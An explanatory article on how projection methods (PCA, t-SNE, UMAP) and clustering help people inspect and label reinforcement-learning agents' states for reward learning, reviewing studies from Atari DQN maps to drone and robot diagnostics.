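# Two-dimensional maps and clusters as aids to human judgement of an AI agent's states

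## Agent states, two-dimensional maps and labels on regions

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and takes an action. Examples include game-playing programs, simulated robots and language models that operate software. To check an agent's behaviour, or to teach it what good behaviour is, people have to judge the situations it gets into. A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, written as a list of numbers, and an agent goes through far more states than anyone can look at. The states can instead be drawn as points on a two-dimensional map, with similar states close together, so that a person can judge a whole region at once. Two kinds of statistical methods make this possible. Projection turns points with many coordinates into points with two or three, and clustering sorts points into groups.

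### What a state is, and why nobody inspects them one by one

Curran, Brys and colleagues (2015), in *Using PCA to Efficiently Represent State Spaces*, trained an agent to play a public remake of the video game Super Mario Bros. They described each state with nine numbers. Some record whether Mario, the player's character, can jump, is on the ground or can shoot fireballs. Others record his direction of movement, the obstacles ahead, the directions of enemies at close and middle range, and the position of the nearest enemy. These numbers allow 3.24 × 10¹⁰ possible states, which would take a person about a thousand years to view at one per second.

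The agent visits only a small part of that space, but that part still contains many states. An agent that acts ten times a second passes through 36,000 states in an hour. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) allows a person three seconds to decide which of two states is better, which is a low estimate. At that rate, dividing the hour's states into 18,000 pairs and judging each pair once would take fifteen hours. Active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which items the person labels next, reduces the number of questions. Maps also reduce the work, by making each answer cover more states.

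The same situation can be described by different lists of numbers. The observed state is what the environment delivers, such as pixels, sensor readings or coordinates. A *representation* is a list that a network computes from the observation, such as the activity of one of its layers. The two lists can differ in length and in which states they place close together. Two game screens with different backgrounds are far apart as pixels, but they may be close together in a layer used to predict the coming score. A single bullet changes only a few pixels but may change the prediction completely. The better list depends on what the labeller has to judge. Pixels may be enough for judging how a scene looks, while a layer trained on reward may be better for judging the agent's prospects. However, training can lead the network to discard information the labeller needs, and no projection can recover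 information that is missing from the chosen list.

### The chain from sampled states to labels

The system that Zhang and colleagues built, CLRVis, goes through every step, so it makes a good first walk along the chain.

The program first runs the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions) and records the states that come up. Only these states can appear on the map, and a half-trained agent tends to repeat the same few things. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this lack of variety was keeping their agent stuck in poor behaviour, so in each run they switched from the current policy to random actions at a randomly chosen moment.

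CLRVis represents each state as a long list of numbers, made by joining two lists end to end. One comes from a network trained on pictures of the states so that similar-looking pictures get similar numbers. The other comes from the reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict how good a state is. States have similar joined lists when they look alike and when the reward model already scores them alike. t-SNE, a projection method, then turns each joined list into a point on the screen.

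The user hovers over a point to see the picture of that state. After looking at some examples, the user draws a loop around a set of points with a lasso tool, repeats this for several regions, and types in the regions' order from worst to best. The program gives every state in a region that region's rank, trains the reward model on these ranks, and trains the agent on the reward model. It then repeats the process with new states.

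Most of the saving and most of the risk come from applying one label to every state in a region. The person may have looked at only ten pictures in a region of two hundred states, so the other 190 labels depend on the assumption that states close together on the map deserve the same judgement. If one state in twenty differs from the rest in a way that matters, ten examples picked at random will miss all such states about 60% of the time.

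People readily make that assumption because it is part of how they see. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a long review of the field by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), connects the appeal of flat maps to the Gestalt principles of perception, under which people take objects near each other to be similar. The review defends maps as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. A labeller who ranks regions usually skips that testing, because the rank becomes training data as soon as they enter it.

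### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of the common projections and still the usual choice. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which surveys biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that PCA is used much more often than newer methods such as t-SNE and UMAP.

*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) introduces the method with a ball on a spring. The ball moves back and forth along a line, but the experimenters do not know this and film it with three cameras set at odd angles. Each camera gives two coordinates, so every moment yields six numbers, and ten minutes at 120 frames per second yields 72,000 sets of six numbers. One number per moment, the ball's position along the line, would have been enough. Principal component analysis (PCA) recovers that number by finding the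 direction in the six-dimensional space along which the data spread out most.

The calculation starts by subtracting the average from each measurement. It then computes the covariance matrix $S$, a square table with the variance of each measurement on the diagonal and, elsewhere, the covariance of each pair. For a direction $a$ of length one, the variance of the data along it is $a^{\top} S a$. The direction that makes this largest satisfies

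$$S a = \lambda a ,$$

which makes it an eigenvector of $S$, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along it. The second axis is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. To draw a map, one keeps the first two axes and gives each state two coordinates, its positions along $a_1$ and $a_2$. The usual measure of quality is the share of the total variance that the map keeps, $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/\sum_k \lambda_k$. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, mention 70% as a common and subjective cut-off for deciding how many axes to retain, although anyone who wants a picture takes two or three whatever the share.

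Each PCA axis is a weighted sum of the original measurements, so a reader can look up the weights and find out what left and right mean. Researchers also use PCA to shrink long lists of numbers to between 10 and 100 before running another algorithm.

Shlens writes that PCA assumes large variances mark important structure, and calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. For example, a vehicle's state might consist of three uncorrelated numbers: position, with variance 100; speed, with variance 25; and fuel, as a fraction of a full tank, with variance 0.1. The covariance matrix is diagonal, so the PCA axes are position, speed and fuel, in that order. A two-dimensional map using the first two axes leaves out fuel but keeps 125 of the 125.1 units of variance, or 99.9%, which makes it nearly perfect by the usual measure.

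The map also leaves out fuel. A vehicle at position 12 and speed 3 lands on the same point whether its tank is full or empty. Zooming in does not separate the two cases, so a labeller who marks the region "fine, carry on" has approved a vehicle that is about to stop. Variance measures how much a variable's values spread in the sample, which depends on the chosen units, and does not measure how important the variable is.

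Changing the units alone can reverse the result. Recording fuel as a percentage instead of a fraction multiplies its variance by 10,000, from 0.1 to 1,000, and PCA then puts fuel first and drops speed. Jolliffe and Cadima describe the standard precaution of dividing each measurement by its standard deviation before running PCA.

| How fuel enters the data | Share of variance: position | Speed | Fuel | What the two-axis map drops |
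|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of a tank | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% | Fuel |
| Percentage of a tank | 8.9% | 2.2% | 88.9% | Speed |
| All three standardised | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | A third of the variance, in no particular direction |

Standardising the variables removes the effect of their units but does not show which variables matter most. When the three variances are equal, PCA has no basis for ranking the axes, so small chance differences in the sample determine which plane the map shows.

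Something similar to the fuel example happened in the Mario study. When Curran and colleagues computed the principal components of their agent's states, jumping, standing on the ground and direction of movement dominated the first few components, because these change constantly. The features for enemies right next to Mario fell entirely into the last few. With four dimensions, the agent learned faster and scored better over the training period than with the full nine, but with fewer than four it quickly settled on bad policies. The map would be less useful to a labeller looking for moments of danger, because it drops the features for nearby enemies first.

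A high share of variance does not settle how to read a picture's shape either. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate PCA with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth, where two axes keep about 95% of the variance and a compact group of points appears to be one species. Marchetti (2026) reanalysed the teeth in *Beyond Explained Variance* and reports a ring with no clusters. The ring appears in the t-SNE map under cosine distance, which compares only the angles between lists of numbers and ignores their lengths, and it disappears under ordinary straight-line distance. The ring is open to doubt because any nearly flat cloud centred on its own average will spread around a circle once lengths are ignored. The dispute does establish that the choice of distance can decide whether a viewer finds groups.

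### t-SNE

Unlike PCA, which is designed to preserve the overall spread of the states, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) is designed to keep neighbours together. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) presented the method. The method turns distances between states into probabilities of being neighbours, does the same for distances on the map, and then moves the map points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

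The first set consists of the input affinities. For states $x_i$ and $x_j$,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)} .$$

This is the probability of picking $j$ at random from all the states other than $i$, when each is weighted by a bell curve centred on $i$. The probability falls with distance from $i$, almost to zero for distant states. Each state has its own curve width, $\sigma_i$, which determines how close another state must be to have a good chance of being picked.

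Perplexity sets those widths. It equals $2^{H}$, where $H = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$ is the entropy of the lottery in bits. If a state's lottery gave 30 others equal odds and the rest none, its perplexity would be exactly 30, so the number can be read as roughly how many neighbours each point has. The user picks one value, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives each state that perplexity. The curve is narrow where states are dense and wide where they are sparse, so an isolated state has about as many effective neighbours as one in a dense region. Suppose an agent fell into some rare kind of trouble five times and the user chose a perplexity of 30. Each of those five states has only four others of its kind, so the method has to take the rest of its neighbours from states of other kinds.

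The algorithm then averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$ for $n$ states, so that even an outlier has some pull on the layout.

On the map a different curve applies. Two dimensions have much less room than ten: in ten dimensions 11 points can all lie at the same distance from one another, and on paper only three can. If the map used a bell curve too, states at moderate distances would find no space and would crush together in the middle, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. They therefore gave the map a curve with a heavy tail, a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom. For map points $y_i$ and $y_j$ the output affinity is

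$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}} .$$

Suppose a state has two neighbours, one at distance $\sigma$ and one at distance $3\sigma$. Leaving aside the normalising sums, their input weights are 0.61 and 0.011. A bell curve on the map would reproduce those weights at distances of 0.71 and 2.12, still a ratio of three. The heavy-tailed curve reproduces them at 0.81 and 9.4, a ratio of nearly twelve. t-SNE makes room on the map by turning moderate distances in the data into wide gaps, which is one reason not to read the width of a gap as a measurement.

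The remaining task is to choose the positions $y$. t-SNE minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities,

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

The penalty is large when the map places true neighbours far apart (large $p_{ij}$, small $q_{ij}$) and small when it places points that are not neighbours close together. The layout starts as a tiny random cloud and changes in small steps, as if springs joined every pair of points, pulling where the map distance is too large and pushing where it is too small. In the original experiments the process ran for 1,000 steps. During the first 50, the program multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by four. This step, called early exaggeration, packs the natural groups tightly so that they can move past one another into a good arrangement.

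Before running t-SNE, van der Maaten and Hinton used PCA to reduce their data to 30 dimensions. Many later users do the same, so a t-SNE map may be missing whatever PCA discarded. In the vehicle example, fuel would barely affect the map even without PCA, because the squared distance between two randomly chosen vehicles is 250.2 on average, and fuel contributes only 0.2 of that.

Because the start is random and the cost function has many local minima, a second run may produce a different map. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports some datasets whose clusters and outliers change from run to run, and others whose map stays the same but shows noise. Stability on its own is therefore poor evidence that a cluster is real. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a viewer cannot always infer from the map how strongly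 the data cluster or how extreme an outlier is. It also cites a proof that any map with a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) has much the same aim but builds the map differently. In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive the method from topology, but they also describe the program as working in two phases. It first builds a network of links between neighbours, then lays the network out in two dimensions.

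To build the network, the program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each state and notes the distance $\rho_i$ to the nearest of them. It gives the link from $i$ to $j$ the strength

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

and picks $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ strengths add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour always gets strength 1, however far away it is, so every state has at least one full-strength link. Where the strengths in the two directions differ, UMAP combines them as $u + v - uv$, which is the probability that at least one of two independent events occurs. Strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 combine to 0.7.

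The layout phase pulls linked points together and pushes unlinked ones apart, to minimise the cross-entropy between the link strengths in the data and the corresponding closeness on the map. The cross-entropy has one term that grows when the map separates linked states and another that grows when it puts unlinked states together, an error that t-SNE penalises only lightly. To save time, the program computes repulsion against only a few randomly sampled points at each step. It starts from an arrangement calculated from the network instead of a random one. Speed was a large part of the method's appeal. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits, the 2018 implementation took 87 seconds, compared with 1,450 for the t-SNE program in the same test.

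Two settings that shape a UMAP map are the number of neighbours and the minimum distance. A small number of neighbours shows fine detail and tends to break the data into many pieces, while a large number shows the broad layout and blurs the detail. The minimum distance controls how tightly points may pack, and McInnes and colleagues call it essentially aesthetic. A group of points may therefore look dense only because of this setting, which could mislead a labeller into lassoing it as a single region. They also warn that UMAP's axes, unlike those of PCA, have no specific meaning, and that the method can find structure in noise much as people find constellations among the stars.

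### Grouping before or after the projection

The labeller's lasso is one way to form regions. Clustering algorithms do it without a hand.

k-means needs the number of groups, $k$, in advance. It places $k$ centres, often at random, assigns every state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the total squared distance between states and their centres or leaves it alone, so the process always ends, though not always at the best grouping, and a different start can give a different answer. It also returns $k$ groups whether or not the data contain any. Asked for two clusters of an evenly filled disc, it cuts the disc in half.

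Agglomerative clustering, the usual form of hierarchical clustering, starts with every state as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one remains. The user must choose how to measure the distance between groups. It can be the distance between their nearest members, the distance between their farthest members, the average distance over all pairs, or, in Ward's method, the increase in internal spread that the merger would cause. The mergers form a tree, or dendrogram, in which the height of each joint shows how far apart two groups were when they merged. Cutting the tree divides the states into regions, which are more numerous and narrower the lower the cut. A person can therefore begin with a large group, look at some examples, and move down a branch if the examples do not belong together.

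De Bodt and colleagues find it odd that maps draw more criticism than clustering. Clustering also depends on subjective choices, and it can distort the data more because it forces a continuous range of states into separate groups.

Whether clustering comes before or after projection matters a good deal. Clustering before projection works on the original numbers or on the network's representation, and the map only displays the result. If the projection splits a cluster, its colour appears in two places on the map, which warns the viewer. Clustering after projection works on the two map coordinates, so it can't separate groups that the projection merged, and it treats the pieces of a split group as separate clusters. A person who lassoes a region of the map is clustering after projection, by eye. To run many trials without paying a person, Zhang and colleagues also wrote a simulated labeller,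 which applies agglomerative clustering to the t-SNE plot and so has the same limit. In the example of the three-number vehicle, clustering after PCA can never separate full tanks from empty ones. Clustering before PCA can, but only if someone first rescales fuel so that it affects the clustering.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A label can be a category such as "safe", or a score, but people are unreliable when they have to put numbers on a continuous scale. Many systems therefore ask for a pairwise comparison, a judgement that one of two states is better than the other. The Bradley–Terry model turns such judgements into scores. It supposes that each state $s$ has a reward $r(s)$ and that a person prefers $s_0$ to $s_1$ with probability

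$$P(s_0 \succ s_1) = \frac{e^{r(s_0)}}{e^{r(s_0)}+e^{r(s_1)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(s_0)-r(s_1))}} .$$

Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred in a comparison. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward leaves them unchanged, and the comparisons cannot fix an absolute zero.

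In a reward model a neural network computes $r(s)$ from the state. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded judgements probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum \left[\, y\log P(s_0 \succ s_1) + (1-y)\log\left(1-P(s_0 \succ s_1)\right) \right],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $s_0$ and 0 otherwise. When the model gives a preference 95% and the person agrees, the loss is about 0.05. When the person disagrees it is about 3, and the training step moves the two rewards towards each other. The finished model can score states that nobody has judged, and the agent then trains to reach states with high scores.

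Ranking regions produces many comparisons at once. If region A ranks above region B, CLRVis records that every state in A ranks above every state in B. Five regions of twenty states each give ten pairs of regions and 400 comparisons per pair, or 4,000 in total. Collecting them one at a time, at three seconds each, would take more than three hours. Zhang and colleagues do not expect a proportional gain, since many of the comparisons are near-copies that add little information.

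Errors multiply in the same way. A single state in the wrong region affects 80 of those 4,000 comparisons. The loss counts them as 80 separate pieces of evidence, although the person made one judgement and may never have looked at that state. In the vehicle example the error would be systematic, because full and empty tanks at the same position and speed always lie in the same region and have the same rank. Even if the reward model received fuel as an input, nothing in the comparisons would train it to score them differently. An agent trained on that reward model would score as well with an empty tank as with a full one.

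## Maps of the states of an Atari-playing network

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical reward. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in 2015 by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, presented the deep Q-network, or DQN. The network learned 49 Atari 2600 games from only the pixels on the screen and the score, and played at about the level of a professional games tester. For each action $a$ available in a state $s$, it estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, and the highest estimate also serves as the value of the state. The network's last hidden layer, just before the output, condenses the screen into 512 numbers, and Mnih and colleagues mapped this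 representation.

Mnih and colleagues mapped states from the game Space Invaders, which a person played for 30 minutes and the agent for two hours. They ran t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbours together, on the network's representation of both players' states, and coloured the person's states orange and the agent's blue. The two colours formed similar structures with overlapping clusters. Mnih and colleagues concluded that the representation also works for states that another player reaches, and that the agent follows sequences of states like those in human play. The map supports the first conclusion better than the second. The overlap means that the network encodes the two players' states similarly, although it does not show that the value estimates for the person's states are right. The map does not show the order of the states, so two players who passed through the same states in different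 orders would produce the same picture.

### What the first full study recorded

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, turned this kind of plot into a method for finding out what an agent has learned. They trained DQN agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and collected 120,000 states per game. For each state they recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer, the screen image, the Q-values, the time, the reward, the action, and whether the game ended. They also computed a saliency map, which marks the pixels the value estimate is most sensitive to. They used PCA to reduce each state's activations to 50 numbers, then t-SNE to place the states on a two-dimensional map.

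The maps use the network's activations rather than pixels because two nearly identical screens can call for opposite actions. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, a few pixels show whether a rescued diver is on board. Surfacing with a diver refills the oxygen, but if the submarine surfaces without one, the player loses a life.

Zahavy and colleagues also extracted hand-made features from the game images, such as the positions of the player and enemies and the number of lives. Their viewing tool lets the analyst colour the points by one of these features, or by a recorded quantity such as value, from blue for low to red for high. The analyst can also filter the map to show only the points in a certain range. Clicking a point shows its screen and saliency map, and two buttons step backwards and forwards through the game. A three-dimensional version of the map uses arrows to show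 how the agent moves from state to state.

The analysts named the clusters by hand. They coloured the map by one feature after another, looked at examples, and described each cluster by what its states had in common. When a cluster had a clear entrance and exit, they called it an option, the reinforcement learning term for a skill that starts in certain situations, runs for many steps and then stops.

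### The skills they found in three games

In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a layer of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side, so that the ball gets above the bricks and destroys many from there. The features were the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks, and whether at least one column was clear. Three clusters, which differ in the ball's position and direction, contain the states in which the agent digs on the left. The agent stayed in these clusters until the tunnel was open, and it always left for the later clusters through a single spot on the three-dimensional map. The value estimates rose as the tunnel deepened and peaked when it opened.

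One of the later clusters comes from a bug in the emulator (the program that imitates the console) that lets the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave the states in this cluster the same high values as states with a finished tunnel, so Zahavy and colleagues argued that the network represents how the game behaves and not only how it looks. They also found a weakness in the agent when they coloured the map by time. When few bricks were left, the agent kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting a brick.

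The agent played Seaquest badly, scoring about 5,000 points against about 100,000 for human experts. The map for this game divided mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver. The analysts identified a refuelling skill, in which the agent picks up a diver, keeps shooting until the oxygen is critically low, and then surfaces. The skill was imperfect, because in another region of the map the agent surfaced without first using up its oxygen.

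The filters also showed that the agent never entered the bottom third of the screen and never held more than two divers, although the big bonus requires six. Its value estimates varied with the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but did not rise when a diver was on board or within reach. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted a diver whom the agent was shooting at, and sometimes did not highlight the diver. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the agent had not learned what collecting divers means. A labeller who saw a separate cluster of states with a diver on board could easily have named it "rescuing divers" and credited the agent with a goal it did not have.

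In Pacman, the features included the player's position, the number of bricks left to eat, the distance to the nearest ghost, and whether the ghosts were vulnerable. The clusters grouped states by the number of remaining bricks and the player's location. The agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order (bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left), and one cluster contained states in which it hid from the ghosts in the top-left corner. Another contained the states in which a bonus box worth 100 points was visible. The network gave these states lower values because DQN training clips every reward to between −1 and 1, which makes the box count for no more than an ordinary one-point brick.

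The maps also showed a problem with the initial states of several games. A DQN state includes several past frames, and at the start of a game, when there are none, the program fills the gap with zeros. These states formed separate zones on the maps, and the network estimated their values incorrectly. Zahavy and colleagues suggested repeating the first frame instead.

### What the layout contributed and what the analysts added

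t-SNE received only the activations. It had no access to oxygen levels, tunnels or divers, so every name on the map came from a feature, a screenshot or a saliency map. Zahavy and colleagues write that filtering by hand-made features revealed patterns that nobody could have seen otherwise, and that the drawback is the manual work.

| Finding | Contribution of the layout | Contribution of the analysts |
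|---|---|---|
| Breakout: a tunnel-digging skill | Groups of states with a single exit | Time order, ball position and direction, the clear-column feature |
| Breakout: the emulator bug | A separate group | Screenshots |
| Breakout: the ball stuck in a loop | Repeated states close together | Colouring by time, screenshots |
| Seaquest: no visits to the bottom of the screen | None needed | The position feature |
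| Seaquest: shooting at divers | None | Saliency maps, screenshots |
| Pacman: a fixed order of bonus bricks | Groups by location and bricks left | A histogram of collection times |
| Several games: misjudged initial states | Separate zones | Start-of-game markers, value estimates |

The emulator bug is the best evidence for the map's usefulness, because the list of features has no entry for it. The map grouped the odd states together, where someone could notice them and look at the screens. The Seaquest findings are weaker evidence, because a simple tally of the submarine's depth would have shown that it never went near the bottom, and the evidence that it shot at divers came from single screens. The choice of features also limits what such a study can find. If nobody had extracted the number of divers on board, the analysts could not have coloured the map by it, and they might have given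 states with and without a diver the same label.

### Clusters that respect time order

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) criticised the earlier study, which two of them had helped to write. They wrote that reading the map by hand was tedious and took an experienced eye, and that no quantitative evidence supported the claim to have observed skills. They wanted to find the clusters with an algorithm and test them with measurements.

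k-means and similar clustering methods suit this task badly because they treat every state as an independent draw, whereas each frame of a game follows from the one before. They may put one frame in cluster A, the next in B and the next in A again, even though the agent is doing the same thing throughout. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) point out in *Visualizing Dynamics* that the resulting models have too many transitions to analyse and do not fit the data.

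Their remedy is a version of k-means that looks at a window of time. It assigns the state at time $t$ to the cluster whose centre $\mu_i$ is closest to the whole stretch of play from $w$ steps before to $w$ steps after:

$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_j-\mu_i\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose two centres lie at 0 and 10 on a line and the agent passes through 2, 3, 6, 3 and 2. Ordinary k-means assigns the 6 to the second centre, which is 4 away, rather than the first, which is 6 away, and records two transitions. With $w=1$ the algorithm compares the stretch 3, 6, 3 with each centre. The sums of squared distances are 54 for the first centre and 114 for the second, so the 6 stays with its neighbours. This removes flicker, but it would also miss a real emergency that lasted one frame.

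The researchers then use the clusters to build what they call a semi-aggregated Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard description of an agent's task, in terms of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. In the simplified model, clusters replace the states, and skills that last many steps and lead from one cluster to another replace the single actions. The program estimates the probability $P_{ij}$ of moving from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$ by counting how often the agent does so, and calculates the average length and reward of each such move. It then draws the model on top of the t-SNE map, with an average screen image for each cluster and arrows for the skills.

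An extended version of *Graying the black box*, by Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), uses a toy example to explain why the representation of states matters for clustering. An agent walks through a maze to a ball and returns by an overlapping route. Clusters based on position alone mix the outward and return journeys. If the analyst mirrors the coordinates of every state visited after the agent reaches the ball, the two journeys separate and each cluster matches one skill. The analysts knew which transformation to apply in this example, but for the Atari games they relied on the network to have learned a suitable representation.

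The researchers clustered the Atari states by three numbers, the two map coordinates and the value estimate, rather than by the 512 activations. They had tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but found the three-number version fast and liked its results. Because the algorithm uses only these three numbers, it cannot separate states that t-SNE has merged unless their value estimates differ.

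To choose among models with 15 to 25 clusters and windows of 1 to 7 steps, Baram and colleagues used four measures:

- **Value error** is the normalised distance between the cluster values that the simplified model implies and the network's own estimates, averaged over each cluster.
- **Inertia** is the total squared distance from states to their cluster centres, as in k-means.
- **Entropy** is $-\sum_i |C_i| \sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$, where $|C_i|$ is the number of states in cluster $i$. A cluster that always leads to the same next cluster adds nothing to it.
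- **Intensity factor** compares movement within clusters with movement between them, and favours skills that last longer.

The four measures conflict. Short windows give compact clusters with tangled transitions, while long windows give looser clusters in which the agent stays longer. The researchers ranked the models on each measure and picked the first to appear near the top of all four lists.

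None of 10,000 models built from random clusters beat the chosen model on any of the measures. This is weak evidence, since random clusters ignore both the map and the order of play, and a model could beat them without matching the agent's real skills. The other checks are more informative. The model's values were close to the network's, and in most clusters the agent scored better in games where it more often made the move that the model rated best. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the skills depend on the clustering and reflect its artefacts, and that the model shows little about what the agent does within a skill.

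The graphs can also help a labeller spot mixed regions. In Ben Zrihem and colleagues' 20-cluster model of Breakout, one cluster had a single main exit and a clear average image of the agent digging the left tunnel. Two others led to many different clusters and had blurred average images. A person could reasonably give the first cluster one label but should split the other two before labelling them. However, the method discards transitions with a probability below 0.1. If 5% of the agent's moves out of a region led to a lost life, the graph would have no arrow for them.

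Baram and colleagues also tested whether the model could detect a game that was going badly. They estimated one set of transition probabilities from the highest-scoring games and another from the lowest-scoring. They then followed the agent through new games and stopped a game once the agent's path became more likely under the probabilities from the lowest-scoring games.

| Game | Average score, all games | Average score, games not stopped |
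|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 |

The agent played no better than before, although they present the difference as a performance gain. The rule removed weak games from the average, so the figures measure how well the rule identifies those games. The rule is still useful, at least in Breakout and Seaquest, to a person who has time to watch only some of the games.

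### Three drone policies

A fair test of a map would use an agent with a known defect. Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) came close to this with a simulated drone in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*. The drone saw the scene through a camera, could move left, forward or right, and earned reward for reaching cubes in front of it. The researchers trained three policies. The first collected almost all the cubes, they stopped training the second before it had learned anything, and the third collected cubes ahead or to the right but avoided those on the left.

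For each policy, t-SNE arranged the drone's camera images on a map, and each image was tinted by the action the drone took: red for forward, green for left and blue for right. On the good policy's map, images of the same colour were mostly grouped together. On the untrained policy's map, the colours were scattered because the drone chose its actions without regard to what it saw. The third map had no green, which means the drone did not go left in any of its images.

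The missing colour exposes the defect, but this is due to the tint rather than the layout, which only sorts the camera images by similarity. A count of the actions would also show zero moves to the left, without any map. The map could add context, since a viewer can find the images with a cube on the left and see which action the drone chose instead. That would matter more for a subtler fault. If a drone turned left in open space but never towards a cube, its map would contain plenty of green, and the viewer would have to notice that green was missing from the images with a cube on the left.

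Luo and colleagues also knew about the fault before they drew the map, so the study does not show that someone without that knowledge would have found it. They got more detail from other tools. By generating images designed to trigger each action, they found that the limited policy responded slightly to an obstacle on the left, but "forward" outweighed that response. They traced the fault to a learning rate that was too high. The drone had succeeded early by going right and forward, and training then eliminated the left turn. Scattered colours on the map do not prove that a policy is bad, because these policies choose actions at random according to probabilities, and even a good one can take different actions on similar images.

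### Later tools

Several later tools made such maps easier to browse. *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) projects the agent's replay buffer, the store of past experiences it learns from. Each point is one experience, and hovering over it shows the state, action, reward and next state. Other panels follow the states, actions and rewards through a game. The paper describes a prototype and reports no test with users.

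Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *S-RL Toolbox*, added something that the Atari studies lacked, a numerical check of the representation against the truth. Their toolbox is for robots that learn to compress camera images into a few numbers. It includes a clickable map coloured by reward, and uses PCA when the representation has more than three dimensions. In simulation the program also knows the true state $\tilde s$, such as the robot's position relative to its target. For each learned state $s$ it finds the $k$ nearest neighbours and measures how far apart they really are:

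$$\text{KNN-MSE}(s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s'\in \mathrm{KNN}(s,k)}\lVert \tilde s-\tilde s'\rVert^2 .$$

A low score means that neighbours in the representation are also neighbours in reality, and a labeller needs this to be true before giving them the same label. For a mobile robot with a fixed target, an autoencoder (a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it) scored 0.017, close to the 0.010 of the true state. When the target moved between episodes, the autoencoder scored 0.72, compared with 0.016 for the true state. Raffin and colleagues noticed that autoencoders fail to reconstruct small objects even when the task depends on them.

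Their second measure is the correlation between each true coordinate and the best-matching learned one. They call the average of these correlations a good indicator of how well an agent will learn from the representation, but their results include an exception. Agents trained with two of the methods earned average rewards of 5 and 138, although the methods' average correlations were nearly equal, at 0.37 and 0.38. The average doesn't show that the method with the lower reward tracked the target better and the robot worse.

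A map of states can also look reassuring while training is failing. In *RLInspect*, Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024) used a form of PCA to map the states of an agent learning to balance a pole on a cart. The states used for training covered much the same area of the map as the rest, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent had trained effectively on everything it had encountered. In the same run, other panels showed the agent's confidence in its actions falling from about episode 650, and the gradients (the signals that adjust the network) shrinking almost to zero between episodes 666 and 672. The state map shows where the agent has been and how its training data were distributed, but not whether the network is still learning.

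Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, also tested their reading of the clusters by changing what the agent did. Their agent drives an underpowered car out of a valley, sometimes by first backing up the opposite hill to gain speed. They reduced a 64-number layer to 13 dimensions with PaCMAP, a method similar to UMAP, and clustered stretches of the agent's path instead of single states. This gave 42 clusters, compared with 17 without the reduction. They then plotted the clusters by the car's actual position and speed, so the final plot had no projection error.

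In two places the agent's behaviour within a cluster looked inconsistent. From one starting point, Remman and Lekkas forced the first action to be full acceleration to the left, and the total reward rose from 17 to 22, so the car arrived five time steps sooner. From another, they forced three accelerations to the right, and the reward rose from 37 to 41. These are single cases in a task with only two state variables, and Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that someone who knew the task could have found the faults without clustering. Their procedure is still a useful model because they tested their judgement against rewards that could have shown it to be wrong.

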